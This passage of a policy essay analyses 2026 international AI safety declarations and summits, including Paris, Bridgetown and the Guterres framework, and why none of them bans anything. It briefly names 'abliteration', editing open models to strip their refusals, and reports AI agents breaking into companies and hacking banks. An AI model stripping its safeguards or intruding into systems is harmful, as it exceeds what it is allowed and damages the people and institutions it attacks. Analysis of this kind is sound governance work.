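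Elsewhere, the signatories acknowledge the risk of "abliteration" in open-weight models, a technique for editing a downloaded model to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They want to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but they don't explain how.

The signatories also "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised. Despite its strict wording, this commitment may require very little, because developers in the EU already have to comply with the AI Act and there is nothing to comply with in a country without such standards. Independent evaluation of models applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

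In a message to the Bridgetown summit two weeks later, Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles in order to enter markets. The Beijing scientists had proposed something similar for countries that lacked rules against crossing red lines. But requiring companies to sign the Paris text would keep few of them out, because a company that rarely considers outside evaluation "appropriate" could sign it without changing much.

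### Bridgetown and Guterres's one-year deadline

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers had ruled out a negotiated text, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), and military AI was not on the agenda. The hosts closed the summit with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite its title, its main request is for governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in the Global South's capacity to use and manage AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the call as a political appeal without firm funding, and found no evidence of promises from Washington or Beijing.

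Poorer countries have reason to ask for this. Global Issues cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A red line on cyberattacks is of limited use to a country that can't detect when an AI system has crossed it.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the most concrete demand of the day. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency, and that a developer should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank. A government could write both terms into its contracts without waiting for a treaty. But the switch would work only against models that people in Barbados use, so it would not stop an agent that attacks the bank from a server abroad.

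Guterres used the occasion to ask for a wider agreement. He wants countries to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the parts: shared safety measures; common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency; independent evaluation of advanced models; and help for countries to carry these out.

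Guterres had named red lines as a priority in July, but none of these parts is a red line. The only ban he called for again in Bridgetown was on autonomous weapons. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that countries would use it to build their own safety systems, which Guterres wants to be compatible rather than identical. The Global Call's goal was enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Guterres is asking for much less, with a deadline eleven months later. His term ends in December, so he will not be in office to press for it.

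### Why there are no bans

Diplomats usually write summit declarations by consensus, so any government can have a sentence removed by refusing to sign. This helps explain why the New Delhi declaration, which 87 states signed, is mild. The need for consensus explains the other texts less well. The Paris Declaration began with six states, and a group that small could have agreed on a ban if it had wanted one. The companies' signatures probably mattered more in Paris, since OpenAI and Anthropic were unlikely to agree to give up a product. Finland and Norway left their appeal open for other leaders to join, and a ban would have discouraged some of them.

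The United States has objected to the idea of international control of AI. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected efforts by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI. He repeated the point in New Delhi, where the United States endorsed a declaration that imposes no controls. The United States also voted against the appointment of the UN's scientific panel. It has become somewhat more willing to talk since the incidents of 2026. It sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and in September President Trump hosted American technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct, which is consistent with opposing binding international limits.

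China regulates AI closely at home, supports a leading role for the UN, and has called since 2023 for AI to remain under human control. It also insists that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and objects to countries using technological advantages to hold others back, mainly referring to American controls on chips. China could see a cap on the size of training runs as another such control, especially while American companies are ahead. It has also proposed its own international AI organisation, with development as a large part of its work.

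The rivalry between the US and China makes both governments more cautious about a ban. Each would have to give up a lead or a chance to catch up in return for a promise from the other that nobody can yet verify. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* concludes that the two countries are moving further apart. Companies also disagree. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed, according to The Express Tribune.

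Most states have no frontier developers to protect, but many of them worry more about being left out than about securing bans. They have seen rich countries restrict a technology after mastering it, and they fear that safety rules will keep advanced models and chips out of their reach. At Bridgetown, participants discussed shared regional pools of AI chips. The Finnish-Norwegian signatories promised not to widen the gap in access.

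These wishes don't have to conflict with red lines. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of help with civilian nuclear power. Governments could similarly offer computing power and safe AI models to countries that accept and enforce the limits. None of the four texts contains such an offer.

### The case for modest texts

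Supporters of these declarations argue that governments need institutions before they can enforce limits. Rebecca Finlay writes in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that a roadmap for dealing with the risks already exists. The record since Bletchley gives this view some support. Britain and the United States created public institutes to test models around the time of the first summit, and other countries followed. The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul were voluntary, but California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish one and follow it. Legislatures can more easily require a practice that companies already say they follow.

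The ozone treaties are the best precedent for this approach. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which required them to cooperate on research but banned no chemicals. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which banned some. The 1992 climate convention is a discouraging precedent. It also began with broad aims and regular meetings, but global carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half.

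The summit declarations became weaker between 2023 and early 2026, even as the testing institutes gained experience. The Bletchley declaration referred to "catastrophic" harm, while the New Delhi declaration didn't mention risk at all. Governments returned to the subject of control only after AI agents had broken into real companies. The institutes were useful by then, but they hadn't created the political will to address it.

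Much may depend on what powers the institution in the Finnish-Norwegian appeal would have once it convened its members. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer countries and most of the poorer ones can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered, and the change binds every party without a new treaty. If states gave an AI institution a similar power, a meeting about a crossed threshold could end in a ban. A single government could block any decision that required consensus, as Russia did in Geneva.
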